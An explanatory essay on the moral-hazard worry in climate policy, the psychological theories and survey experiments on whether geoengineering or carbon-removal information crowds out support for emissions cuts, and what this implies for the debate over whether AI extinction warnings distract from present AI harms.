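# Moral hazard and competing worries in climate policy, and what the evidence implies for AI risk messages

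## The worry that one response to a danger weakens another

In climate policy, moral hazard is the fear that a second remedy for climate change will weaken support for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Critics in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) similarly argue that talk of human extinction draws concern and action away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job loss. Both claims predict how people, governments and companies behave, so researchers can test them, and they have tested the climate claim for longer and far more often. The climate claim is about a second remedy for the same danger, while the AI claim is about a second danger, and this difference affects how far the climate results apply to AI.

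### Four responses to a warming climate

Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, for example by replacing coal plants with wind farms. It addresses the cause of climate change, but its effect on the climate takes decades to become detectable. Adaptation means reducing the damage from climate change, for example with sea walls or drought-resistant farming. A sea wall protects the town that builds it, regardless of how much other countries emit.

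Carbon removal (CDR) means taking carbon dioxide out of the air, as growing forests do. A more contested method is to fertilize the ocean with iron, which feeds algae that absorb carbon dioxide and carry part of it down when they die. Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, count more than a dozen field experiments with iron, and the results cast doubt on how well the method stores carbon.

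Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Many sources call it SRM. The method they discuss most, which they call SAI, is to put reflective particles (aerosols) into the stratosphere. Volcanoes already do this. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in June 1991 put about 10 million tonnes of sulfur into the stratosphere and cooled the earth's surface by an average of 0.5 °C the following year, according to figures that the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen collected in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006). The particles fall out within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. They also don't remove carbon dioxide, which would continue to acidify the ocean.

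The worry is especially strong for solar geoengineering partly because it looks cheap. Keith (2000), in a review of the field, estimated that sulfur particles would cost less than a dollar for each ton of carbon emissions they offset, while cutting emissions by more than about half would cost between 100 and 500 dollars a ton. Keith called the estimates highly uncertain and thought the comparison largely irrelevant to real decisions, because it ignores side effects and who bears them. A government that wants to escape an expensive promise to cut emissions may ignore those caveats.

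### How the fear arose in climate policy

Adaptation was the first response to climate change to be suspected of weakening efforts to cut emissions. Policymakers in the 1980s treated it as an ordinary option. In 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency judged major mitigation economically and politically unfeasible and concluded that adaptation was the best way forward, as the political scientist Ina Möller recalls in SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026). People who wanted emissions cuts therefore had some reason to see adaptation as a rival, and in 1992 Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, called it a "kind of laziness".

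Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* that, for much of two decades, advocates of emissions cuts had regarded adaptation much as religious conservatives regard sex education in schools, as a compromise that would only encourage the behaviour they wanted to stop. The paper gave several reasons why the taboo could not last. Past emissions had made some warming unavoidable. Coastal populations were growing, so storms would do more damage even in a stable climate. And in the Delhi Declaration of 2002, developing countries had asked for more attention to adaptation.

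Pielke and colleagues also argued the reverse, that the focus on mitigation had crowded out adaptation. They gave the example of flooding in the Philippines, where officials had begun to acknowledge a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year but ignored groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. The example shows only that officials noticed the smaller problem and neglected the larger one. They might have neglected groundwater pumping even without the focus on mitigation.

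Gore later changed his mind. Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* quotes him telling *The Economist* that he "used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention". Gore said he changed his mind because poor countries are vulnerable and need help. That is a reason to adapt even if adaptation does subtract from prevention, as are the reasons in the 2007 commentary. The taboo weakened because the need for adaptation became harder to deny, although nobody had yet shown that the fear about prevention was mistaken.

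The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. Strictly, it means taking more risk because someone else bears the loss, as when a driver with full insurance parks in a rough street. Keith applied it to geoengineering in the 2000 review, asking whether merely knowing about a cheap and safe method would weaken the political will to cut emissions. In one of the review's examples, the world has agreed to bring carbon dioxide down to a fixed level by a fixed date, but the coalition behind the agreement is only just strong enough to hold. Someone then proposes a temporary sunshade in space to limit the damage while concentrations are at their peak. The sunshade may be an excellent idea and still do harm if it encourages governments to retreat from the cuts they promised.

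The term "moral hazard" fits climate policy loosely, because a country that emits more in the expectation of solar geoengineering will suffer part of the loss itself, although other countries and later generations will share it. Most climate writers use the term to mean that a second remedy weakens mitigation. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, find arguments of this form throughout the history of American environmentalism, usually against technological fixes.

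Keith reported that analysts were already arguing over whether public reports should mention geoengineering at all. Crutzen's 2006 essay made that argument public. Crutzen noted that sulfate particles from burning fossil fuels contribute to more than 500,000 early deaths a year but also cool the planet, so cleaning the air would add to warming. He calculated that one to two million tonnes of sulfur a year in the stratosphere could replace the lost cooling, at a cost of 25 to 50 billion dollars. He wrote that research on the idea "should not be tabooed", given how badly governments had failed to cut emissions. But he added that the possibility should not serve to justify inadequate climate policies, and that emissions cuts came first. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt was less sure that others would respect this condition, and warned in BioEd Online's news report on the essay that people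 who did not want to do anything about greenhouse gases would seize on such an idea.

Research on solar geoengineering grew quickly after Crutzen's 2006 essay, though Möller points out that US and British research bodies had been holding workshops on the subject since 2003 or 2004. According to SRM360, carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 were more than 25 percent higher than in 2006. This increase doesn't show that the essay weakened efforts to cut emissions, because they were already rising before 2006, as Crutzen had complained, and nobody can observe how emissions would have changed without the essay.

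The fear has had effects, whether or not it is correct. In April 2021 Harvard scientists postponed SCoPEx, an experiment in Sweden, after pressure from Indigenous groups and from environmental organisations such as Greenpeace. The experiment would have released a tiny quantity of particles into the stratosphere. According to Bodansky and Parker, opponents objected that even safe research would distract the public and politicians from cutting emissions, though no one thought the release itself would do environmental damage.

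### The AI dispute since 2023

The corresponding dispute in AI became prominent in the spring of 2023. Existential risk here means the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and immediate harms are those already occurring. The distraction claim is that emphasis on existential risk reduces concern for immediate harms or action on them. People were making this claim before the document that made it famous appeared. On 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to recognise science fiction dressed up as science and to attend instead to today's problems. They were responding to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had begun to warn about the technology, and to an open letter that had called for a temporary halt to its development.

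On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisation also called it crucial to address the harms from AI that people around the world already feel, and it did not present the two concerns as rivals.

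This did not satisfy the critics. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published on the fast.ai website the next day, they asked whether extinction was as pressing as a continuing pandemic, the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine and a changing climate. In June, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editors comparing such talk to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

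Price, a philosopher, answered that sensible regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, and that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before we take it seriously. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, called distraction the most common objection they had heard. They replied that both problems have the same roots. Developers cannot reliably make AI systems behave as intended, and competition pushes companies to release them too early. One of their examples was a health system that allocated care by past spending and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. Stronger auditing would help against errors of this kind and against a future loss of control. They compared this to climate change, where societies have to deal with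 today's air pollution and disasters while preventing worse weather later.

These replies show that one person can hold both concerns without contradiction. Neither Price nor Brauner and Chan offered measurements of whether the public does hold both, or whether a legislature that hears about extinction still finds time to address biased software.

The dispute has continued even though the political attention that produced it has faded. International AI summits concentrated on safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, as Brookings (2025) noted. In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant attention to the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse.

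A newer version of the complaint concerns research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) warns that AI safety research is overtaking AI ethics, the field that studies bias and discrimination, at the main venues. It examines 2,182 papers on AI safety and finds none that names Black communities. But only 28 of those papers, or 1.3 percent, dealt with catastrophic risk, so if safety research is displacing ethics research, work on catastrophic risk can account for very little of the displacement.

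### Competition between remedies and competition between threats

A second remedy for a danger can weaken support for the first by making it look less necessary. Residents who trust a sea wall have less to fear from a rising sea, and perhaps less reason to pay a carbon tax. Human extinction and biased hiring software are not connected in this way, because preventing extinction would not make the software any fairer. If two separate threats compete, they must compete for a shared resource, such as worry, attention, money or legislators' time.

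The finite pool of worry is a hypothesis in psychology that growing worry about one threat reduces worry about others. The finite pool of attention is the same idea applied to what people notice and think about. A rival hypothesis, affect generalization, predicts that worry about one threat spreads to others. The clarion call effect is the opposite of moral hazard. When people hear that scientists are considering something as drastic as dimming the sun, they may conclude that the danger is more serious than they had thought and support prevention more strongly. Crowding out means that promoting one thing reduces support for another, and crowding in means that it increases support. Neither term implies a particular mechanism.

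Studies of adaptation and geoengineering test whether one remedy weakens support for another, while the finite pool of worry and the distraction claim concern whether one threat draws attention from another. An experiment in which people still support mitigation after reading about solar geoengineering is reassuring about competition between remedies, but it is at best indirect evidence about what people do after reading about extinction. Surveys that track worry about climate change through a pandemic or a recession give much more direct evidence.

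Real cases do not always fall on one side of this distinction. Mitigation and adaptation also compete for budgets and political attention, which was part of the complaint in the 2007 commentary. Solar geoengineering can itself frighten people, in which case it acts partly as a threat. Some criticism of extinction talk is also about remedies. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru accused technology leaders of promoting their systems as all-powerful while lobbying for self-regulation, to escape liability under existing laws. That could happen even if nobody became less worried about bias.

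### Attention, worry, support and enacted policy

People on both sides tend to say "distraction" or "moral hazard" without saying what they expect to fall. There are at least four candidates.

Attention is what people notice and talk about. Researchers measure it by counting news stories, internet searches or posts. Worry is an emotion, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how worried they are, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. Policy support is whether a person favours a particular measure, such as a fuel tax or a law on hiring software. Enacted policy is the laws governments pass, the money they spend and the rules they enforce. Climate policy researchers use the term "mitigation deterrence" when governments or companies delay or scale back emissions cuts because they expect another remedy to take the place of those cuts.

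Attention, worry, support for policy and political will can change separately. A war may push climate change off the front pages while readers remain as worried as before, and a worried person may still oppose a fuel tax. A legislature can weaken a bill under pressure from industry without any change in public opinion. So a fall in searches for "algorithmic bias" after many headlines about extinction would be evidence for a finite pool of attention, but it would not show whether anyone wanted less regulation. Likewise, steady public support would not refute Keith's worry, which was about political will.

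The critics of extinction talk make claims about different items on this list. Mittelstadt and Wachter wrote about attention, and *Nature*'s editors wrote about arguments for regulation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) makes the broadest claim, that existential risk diverts talent and funding as well as attention. A survey experiment could test the claim about attention in an afternoon, but it has little chance of detecting a shift in funding that takes years.

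### How researchers test for crowding out

Suppose researchers want to know whether reading about solar geoengineering weakens support for a carbon tax. They could compare people who have heard of geoengineering with people who have not, but the two groups probably also differ in education and politics. An experiment can avoid this problem through random assignment, which means that chance decides who reads the geoengineering text. In a large sample, this makes the groups alike on average in everything except what they read. The people who do not read the text form the control group. If they read an article in favour of wind power instead, a gap between the groups may come from that article raising support rather than from the geoengineering text lowering it.

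To compare studies that use different scales, researchers express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers spread around the average. If support for the tax is measured from 0 to 100 and has a standard deviation of 25 points, a fall of 5 points is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. That is small by a common convention, and would move a person from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile.

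Many studies in this field report no significant effect. This means that chance alone could quite easily have produced a difference as large as the one observed. It does not mean that the effect is zero, or even small. For example, two hypothetical studies might each find that support fell by 1 point on the scale above. With 50 people in each group, the data would be compatible with anything from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 9, while with 1,000 in each group, the range would be from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 1. Neither result is significant, but only the larger study supports the conclusion that any effect was small.

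An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points in either direction, and test whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise that large. Only the bigger study passes. The result depends partly on the limit, since a wide one is easier to satisfy, so researchers should set it before they see the data. Readers may still want to ask whether an effect just inside the limit could decide a close vote.

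## When theory predicts displacement

Some theories from economics and psychology predict that a second remedy will reduce mitigation, and others predict an increase. Reducing mitigation can be the right decision, so theory also has to explain when it would be a mistake.

### The insurance analogy and its critics

A homeowner with fire insurance has less reason to pay for sprinklers, because the insurer will bear most of the loss from a fire. Some nineteenth-century insurers used "moral hazard" to mean customers who set fire to their own property, and others used it to mean careless customers, as Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues recount in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (2021). Economists later defined it as the risk from changes in behaviour that insurance causes and the insurer does not detect. The homeowner without sprinklers fits this definition even without intending to start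 a fire.

In *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, the legal scholar Lin (2013) applied the insurance model to geoengineering. The insurer is the government body that sponsors or approves geoengineering, and the insured are the voters, or the policymakers who might be tempted to do less mitigation. If they believe that someone can cool the planet later, they have less reason to pay for emissions cuts now. Lin concluded that geoengineering would probably weaken mitigation.

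According to Lin, the insurance model assumes that people respond rationally to incentives, that they control how much care they take, and that the payment makes up for the loss. Where an assumption fails, the effect should be weaker, and some of the evidence fits this. One study found that traffic deaths rose by 2 percent for every percentage-point fall in the share of drivers without insurance, but others found smaller effects, perhaps because money does not fully compensate a driver for an injury. Higher benefits for injured workers lead to longer claims and more reported accidents, but not necessarily to more injuries. Researchers attribute this to the higher premiums that employers with poor safety records pay.

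Lin presumed from the evidence on insurance, banking and disaster relief that geoengineering would have the same effect. But the third assumption fits solar geoengineering badly. The technology would leave the oceans acidifying and could disrupt the monsoons in Asia and Africa, so a well-informed person would not expect it to make up for unchecked emissions. The philosopher Martin Bunzl called the fear far-fetched on the similar ground that no policymaker believed geoengineering could be more than a short stopgap.

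Lin answered that people may misjudge the remedy. In a British public dialogue reported in 2010, participants described releasing particles into the stratosphere as effective, although the organisers had told them about the difficulties. They also thought the method "easy to switch off". Stopping the release would be easy, but temperatures would then rebound abruptly. These comments came from a small group, so they show that the misunderstanding occurs but not how common it is.

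Many writers regard "moral hazard" as the wrong name. Lin conceded that the analogy is imperfect, because the same society is partly both insurer and insured. Wagner and Zizzamia point out that there is often no higher authority to shield people from the consequences. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, classify the fear as a version of crowding out. In a later paper, *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, they suggest "lack of self-control" or "risk compensation" as better terms. "Lack of self-control" implies that people are making a mistake they would like to avoid, while "crowding out" leaves open whether they are making a mistake.

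Jebari and colleagues object to the comparison with insurance as well as the name. An insurer expects customers to become less careful and can only adjust the design and price of its policies, whereas a government can build a sea wall and also pass measures that keep emissions falling. They therefore want researchers to compare whole packages of policies, an approach they call risk-response feedback. They add that presenting the remedies as alternatives may itself encourage people to swap one for the other, but they don't measure this effect. Their advice is useful to a government that wants to cut emissions, but one looking for an excuse to stop would leave out the accompanying measures.

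### A small model of two remedies

Simple arithmetic can separate a sensible fall in mitigation from a mistaken one. Let m be the share of its emissions that a society cuts, from 0 to 1. The cuts cost m²/2, so each further cut is more expensive than the one before. Climate damage is D if the society cuts nothing, and D(1 − m) if it cuts a share m. A second remedy, which for simplicity costs nothing, removes a share g of the damage that remains. The total cost to the society is then:

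m²/2 + D(1 − g)(1 − m)

The society should keep cutting until the next small cut costs as much as the damage it prevents. That cut costs m per unit and prevents D(1 − g) of damage per unit, so the best choice is m = D(1 − g).

If D is 0.6 and there is no second remedy, the society should cut 60 percent of its emissions, for a total cost of 0.42. If a remedy removes half the damage (g = 0.5), the best cut falls to 30 percent and the total cost to 0.255. The remaining damage also falls, from 0.24 to 0.21, although emissions are higher. If the society still cut 60 percent, the total cost would be 0.30, so halving mitigation is rational here. Reynolds argues more generally in *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation* that less mitigation could bring net benefits to people and the environment. In the book excerpt *Geoengineering*, the economist Gernot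 Wagner gives the example of a driver who speeds up a little after putting on a seat belt, which may be a sensible choice because driving faster has its advantages.

Now suppose the society believes g is 0.5 when it is really 0.2. It cuts 30 percent, but the best cut is 48 percent. Its total cost is 0.381 instead of 0.3648, so overconfidence adds 0.0162. This extra cost equals half the square of the error in m, so doubling the error quadruples it. Even so, the society is better off than it was without the remedy, when its total cost was 0.42. Hearing of the remedy would leave it worse off only if the true g were below about 0.11. The model leaves out side effects, which would raise that threshold.

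In *Moral Hazards and Geoengineering*, the philosopher Hale (2010) argued that moral hazard alone is not a strong enough reason to reject geoengineering. Within its limits, the model supports this, because the harm depends on how badly people misjudge the remedy and how much good the remedy does, and a fall in mitigation does not show either.

The model predicts less mitigation because it assumes that the remedy removes the same share of the damage however much the society cuts emissions, which makes every cut less valuable. But a sea wall that holds only if the sea rises by less than a metre could make some cuts more valuable, since they might keep the water below the top of the wall. Reynolds mentions that mitigation could also rise because a cheap remedy leaves a society richer, and it may spend part of the saving on cutting emissions.

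### Costs that fall on other countries or later generations

The society in the model bears all the consequences of its decisions. Suppose instead that the people who decide count only half the damage, because the rest falls on other countries or on people not yet born. With D at 0.6 and no second remedy, they cut 30 percent when 60 percent would be best for everyone. With a remedy that removes half the damage, they cut 15 percent when 30 percent would be best. They neglected other people before the remedy existed, and a free and harmless remedy reduces the loss from that neglect from 0.045 to about 0.011.

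However, solar geoengineering would not be free or harmless. Lin notes that it might have to continue for several hundred years to avoid an abrupt rebound in temperature. A generation that relied on it instead of mitigation would leave later generations with the greenhouse gases and the need to keep offsetting their warming. This comes close to moral hazard in the strict sense, because the people taking the risk would not bear the loss.

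*Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni, 2024) reviews more elaborate economic models of these conflicts. In a 2015 model by Juan Moreno-Cruz, two countries first choose how much to cut emissions and then whether to use solar geoengineering. If the countries are alike, the option of geoengineering lowers total mitigation, but it also lowers temperatures, and a planner acting for both countries would also mitigate less. If geoengineering would harm one country much more than the other, the vulnerable country may cut its own emissions further to give the other less reason to use it. Total mitigation can then rise, even beyond the efficient level.

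In a 2012 model by Adam Millard-Ball, a small island state harmed by climate change threatens to use solar geoengineering, and the threat brings other countries into an agreement to cut emissions. Michael Finus and Francesco Furini later showed that such a threat works only if geoengineering's side effects are bad enough for other countries to fear them, but not so bad that nobody believes the island would go ahead.

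The same logic can apply between generations. Timo Goeschl and colleagues modelled a present generation that decides whether to develop solar geoengineering for the next one. If people today fear that their successors would use the technology too readily, they may cut emissions more to reduce the need for it, or they may decide not to develop it.

These models show that rational governments could respond in either direction, but not which response is likely. A country that solar geoengineering would harm may emit too little for its cuts to change other countries' plans, in which case Moreno-Cruz's mechanism would have little effect. Researchers have since tested some of the predictions in group games with real money.

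### How people may respond to a second remedy

Risk compensation means that people who feel safer take more risks. Unlike moral hazard in the strict sense, it does not require an insurer. Drivers may take less care when the law makes them wear seat belts, and children may play more roughly in protective gear. Under the theory, people may give up all, some or none of the gain in safety. James Hedlund's review of the research, which Lin cites, found that people compensated for some safety measures and not for others. Whether they compensated depended on how visible the measure was, how much it changed their sense of risk, what motivated them and how far they could control the risk.

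Two of these conditions suggest a weak effect on the public. Most people have never heard of solar geoengineering, and one household has almost no control over the world's emissions. A minister deciding on a coal phase-out has much more control and may know more about the alternatives.

Geoengineering research could also have the opposite effect, called the clarion call effect, by persuading people that global warming is a serious threat. In 2010 a committee of the British House of Commons considered this "equally plausible".

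Lin doubted this, because the prospect of adapting to flooded coasts had not made people rush to cut emissions. But adaptation may sound less alarming than dimming the sun. Lin also says it is hard to tell whether adaptation has undermined mitigation, since policymakers largely kept adaptation off the agenda in the 1990s. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether adaptation encouraged mitigation.

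In the model, a clarion call raises the damage that people expect. Suppose they hear of a remedy that removes a quarter of the damage (g = 0.25). If they still believe that D is 0.6, the best m falls from 0.6 to 0.45. If the news also persuades them that D is 0.8, the best m stays at 0.6 (0.8 × 0.75). An experiment that measured only support for mitigation would then find no effect, even though people had changed their minds about both the danger and the remedy. The average could also stay at 0.6 if m fell to 0.45 for half the public and rose to 0.75 for the other half, who had become more alarmed.

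Single-action bias is a tendency to take one step against a risk and then stop. The psychologist Elke Weber coined the phrase in 1997 and explained it in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). Worry lasts until a person does something about the risk, and any action can relieve it, whether or not it is the most effective one. Farmers who worried about global warming in the early 1990s typically changed how they farmed, changed how they priced their crops or lobbied the government, but they hardly ever did more than one of these.

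Weber's other examples are less clear. Argentine farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or to buy crop insurance (−0.47). But they may have needed those protections less, as the model predicts for a rational society, or had no money left for them. Radiologists often stop searching an x-ray after they find one abnormality. That is harder to defend, because finding one does nothing about the rest, but it is also very different from choosing between remedies.

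### How worry about one threat may affect another

The finite pool of worry concerns separate threats. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who proposed in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources and therefore prefer to spread emotionally intense events over time. If these resources recover, two threats should compete most when they arrive together, and the older worry should return once the newer one fades.

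The early evidence that worries about separate threats compete came from farmers in the Argentine Pampas. Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004), in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, had them work through the same planting decision twice, the second time with a forecast of La Niña, a climate pattern that usually brings the region less rain. Each time, the farmers rated their worry about politics, the weather and climate, input costs and crop prices from 0 to 10. After the forecast, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing in the country's politics had changed. Farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47 in the two versions of the decision.

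This is thin support for such an influential idea. Ekinci and Van Lange point out in *Lost in between crises* (2023) that the test had only 14 participants. If all 14 gave both ratings, a correlation of −0.50 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to just above zero. Weber's 2006 account reports a fall in worry about politics but does not mention one for input costs or crop prices, which should have drawn on the same pool of worry. Some farmers may also have lowered their second rating for politics to show that the weather now mattered more to them, not because they were less worried about the government.

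Affect generalization predicts the reverse. Ekinci and Van Lange trace it to a 1983 study by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, which showed that the perceived risk of one threat can carry over to others. The COVID-19 pandemic later gave researchers a chance to test both hypotheses on a large scale.

### Telling the accounts apart

Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart by measuring average support for mitigation only once. They also need to measure what changed in people's minds and to compare people for whom the explanations predict different responses.

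| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | People feel safer, and support for mitigation falls most among those who trust the remedy | Support falls just as much among people who think the remedy useless |
| Clarion call effect | Climate change seems more serious, and support rises most among those whom the remedy frightens | Support rises although climate change seems no more serious |
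| Single-action bias | People who have taken one step do less afterwards, even if the step achieved little | Only effective first steps reduce later action |
| Finite pool of worry | As worry about a new threat rises, the same people worry less about older threats | Worry about older threats holds steady or rises |
| Affect generalization | As worry about a new threat rises, the same people worry more about unrelated threats | Worry about unrelated threats holds steady or falls |

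Risk compensation can be rational or mistaken, and a fall in support looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people how much of the damage they expect the remedy to remove and compare the answers with expert estimates. Experts are uncertain about solar geoengineering, so the comparison would reveal only large misjudgements.

The choice of control group also matters, because a text about solar geoengineering reminds readers of climate change, and that reminder alone might raise their support for a carbon tax. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, therefore used two control groups, one that read about climate change and ordinary mitigation and one that read about a different topic. If geoengineering readers are more supportive than the group that read about a different topic but no different from the climate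 group, the reminder probably explains the difference, and we need not assume a clarion call. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also recorded donations and clicks on petitions, because people may not act on the opinions they state. They ran equivalence tests too, but an equivalence test on support alone cannot rule out a clarion call and risk compensation that cancel each other out.

The best way to study competition between threats is to follow the same people over time. Anxious people tend to worry about many things at once, so a single-day survey may find that people who worry more about one threat also worry more about others, even if each person's capacity for worry is limited. If worry about an older threat held steady as a newer one emerged, that would count against both the finite pool of worry and affect generalization, unless the two effects offset each other.

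Nils Markusson, Duncan McLaren and David Tyfield, whose work Jebari and colleagues discuss, argue that entrenched economic and political interests can also lead to mitigation deterrence. Studies of public opinion would miss this route, since an oil company that cites future carbon removal to delay a regulation needs to persuade only a few officials.

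## Experiments that tell people about geoengineering

In theory, a second remedy could weaken mitigation, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. Researchers have run at least twenty experiments in the United States, Britain and Germany to see which happens when people read about solar geoengineering or carbon removal. Most found little or no change in support for mitigation, while some of the others found an increase and some a decrease.

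The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale that studies how people's values shape their views of risk, ran one of the earliest of these experiments. It had people in the United States and Britain assess a scientific study of climate change, and it found no support for moral hazard. Instead, information about geoengineering seemed to narrow the disagreement about climate science between people with different values. Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* gives the sample size as 1,500 people in each country, but it objects that the text about geoengineering was misinformation and went well beyond describing geoengineering as a supplement to emissions cuts. If so, the experiment shows how people respond to a misleading account of geoengineering, and they may respond differently to an accurate one.

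### Optimistic and neutral descriptions

Two American experiments found crowding out. In the first, published in 2017, Victoria Campbell-Arvai, Kim Wolske and two colleagues gave 984 US adults information about carbon removal. Some read about carbon removal in general, and others read about a single method: replanting forests, filtering carbon dioxide out of the air with machines (direct air capture), or burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide. Reading about carbon removal in general, or about either industrial method, made climate change seem less threatening and so lowered support for mitigation. This pattern was stronger among conservatives than liberals. Reading about forests did not make climate change seem less threatening, and it raised conservatives' support for mitigation.

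An indirect effect like this can be larger than the overall change in support. Suppose a text lowers perceived threat by 0.2 points, and each point of perceived threat goes with half a point of support. The indirect effect is then a fall of 0.1 points. If the text also raises support by 0.06 points in another way, support falls by only 0.04 points overall. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found some offsetting effects of this sort. Participants were randomly assigned a text but not a level of perceived threat, so the link between threat and support is only a correlation.

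Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, gave readers different descriptions of geoengineering. A very optimistic text, which suggested that people would not have to do much more about climate change, lowered support for mitigation, but a more moderate text did not. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo interpret the same results slightly differently. They say that support fell under every description, but that the size and significance of the fall varied. On either reading, the effect depended on the description. These readers may have reasoned sensibly from bad information, like the overconfident society in the earlier model.

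Newspapers rarely describe carbon removal so optimistically. Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and communication*, found that most newspaper articles about it follow communication researchers' advice, for example by stressing the need to reduce emissions and not presenting carbon removal as an alternative.

Neutral texts about geoengineering have mostly had no measurable effect. In Fairbrother's *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science* (2016), a nationally representative British sample answered questions about taxes on polluting energy, some of them after reading a brief introduction to solar geoengineering. The introduction did not change most people's willingness to pay the taxes or their trust in climate science. Among conservatives who answered the tax question first, it increased trust in the science.

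*In search of weakened resolve* (Austin and Converse, 2021) reports eight experiments, with 2,514 people in total, that used realistic information about solar geoengineering and carbon removal. The experiments found no compelling evidence that this information strongly or reliably affected commitment to mitigation. Austin's earlier master's thesis, *Geoengineering and Licensing* (2020), measured how urgent mitigation felt to people and how motivated they were to act in environmentally friendly ways, and neither clearly fell.

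The eight experiments averaged 314 participants. With two equal groups, an experiment of that size would miss a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations more than half the time. But if the texts had lowered commitment by that much in every experiment, three or four of the eight should have detected it. Together, the experiments are therefore better evidence against a consistent small effect than any one of them alone, though they don't rule out a very small one.

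The four researchers who reported crowding out from carbon removal in 2017 later nearly withdrew the warning. *Moral hazard or not?* (2022), by Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, reports two further experiments. One was part of a national survey. The other used four groups to test information about carbon removal and information about heat waves, flooding and rising seas, both separately and together. Crowding out was very small or absent, depending on the design. Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022) quotes Hart as concluding that communicators "shouldn't be overly concerned" about the effect.

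### Two reports of crowding in

Merk et al. (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave German adults €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, which pay for emissions cuts elsewhere. Each offset cost €1 and covered 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Before choosing, everyone read about climate change, mitigation and adaptation. One group also read about the benefits and risks of putting particles into the stratosphere. Another read more about future climate change, so that the researchers could separate the effect of reading about geoengineering from the effect of reading a longer text.

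People who read only the basic text bought 4.00 offsets on average. Those who read the longer climate text bought 4.22, and those who read about geoengineering bought 4.59. These differences were not significant. The gap between the geoengineering and basic groups became significant, at 0.77 offsets, only after the researchers adjusted for other variables, including participants' sense of moral obligation and how effective they thought offsets were.

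Adjusting for a variable means comparing people who gave the same answer to a question. This is safe if they answered before reading the text, but it can mislead if they answered afterwards, because the text may have changed their answers. Suppose a text about geoengineering makes some lukewarm supporters of offsets doubt that offsets work. They now count as doubters, but they still buy more offsets than the committed doubters in the control group. Comparing the doubters in the two groups would then show an increase in purchases that the text did not cause. Other patterns could hide a real increase. In this experiment, participants answered several of the questions after buying the offsets, when people who had spent money on them had a reason to call them effective.

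Merk et al. also excluded almost half of the 1,262 people who finished. They dropped 375 for taking less than 12 minutes, 210 for answering "don't know" to important questions and 19 for giving identical answers to block after block. Removing people who did not read the text is reasonable, but all three rules depend on what participants did after random assignment, so the groups may no longer have been comparable among the remaining 658.

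Even so, the raw figures are hard to reconcile with a large fall in mitigation. The confidence intervals in Merk et al. imply that people who read the geoengineering text bought, on average, between about 0.1 fewer and 1.3 more offsets than people who read the basic text. Purchases also did not fall among people who thought geoengineering would be effective, which is where risk compensation should appear. They rose mainly among people who thought it largely ineffective or could not judge. Merk et al. suggest that people bought offsets to make it less likely that anyone would use the technology. However, people who approved of laboratory research on it also bought more.

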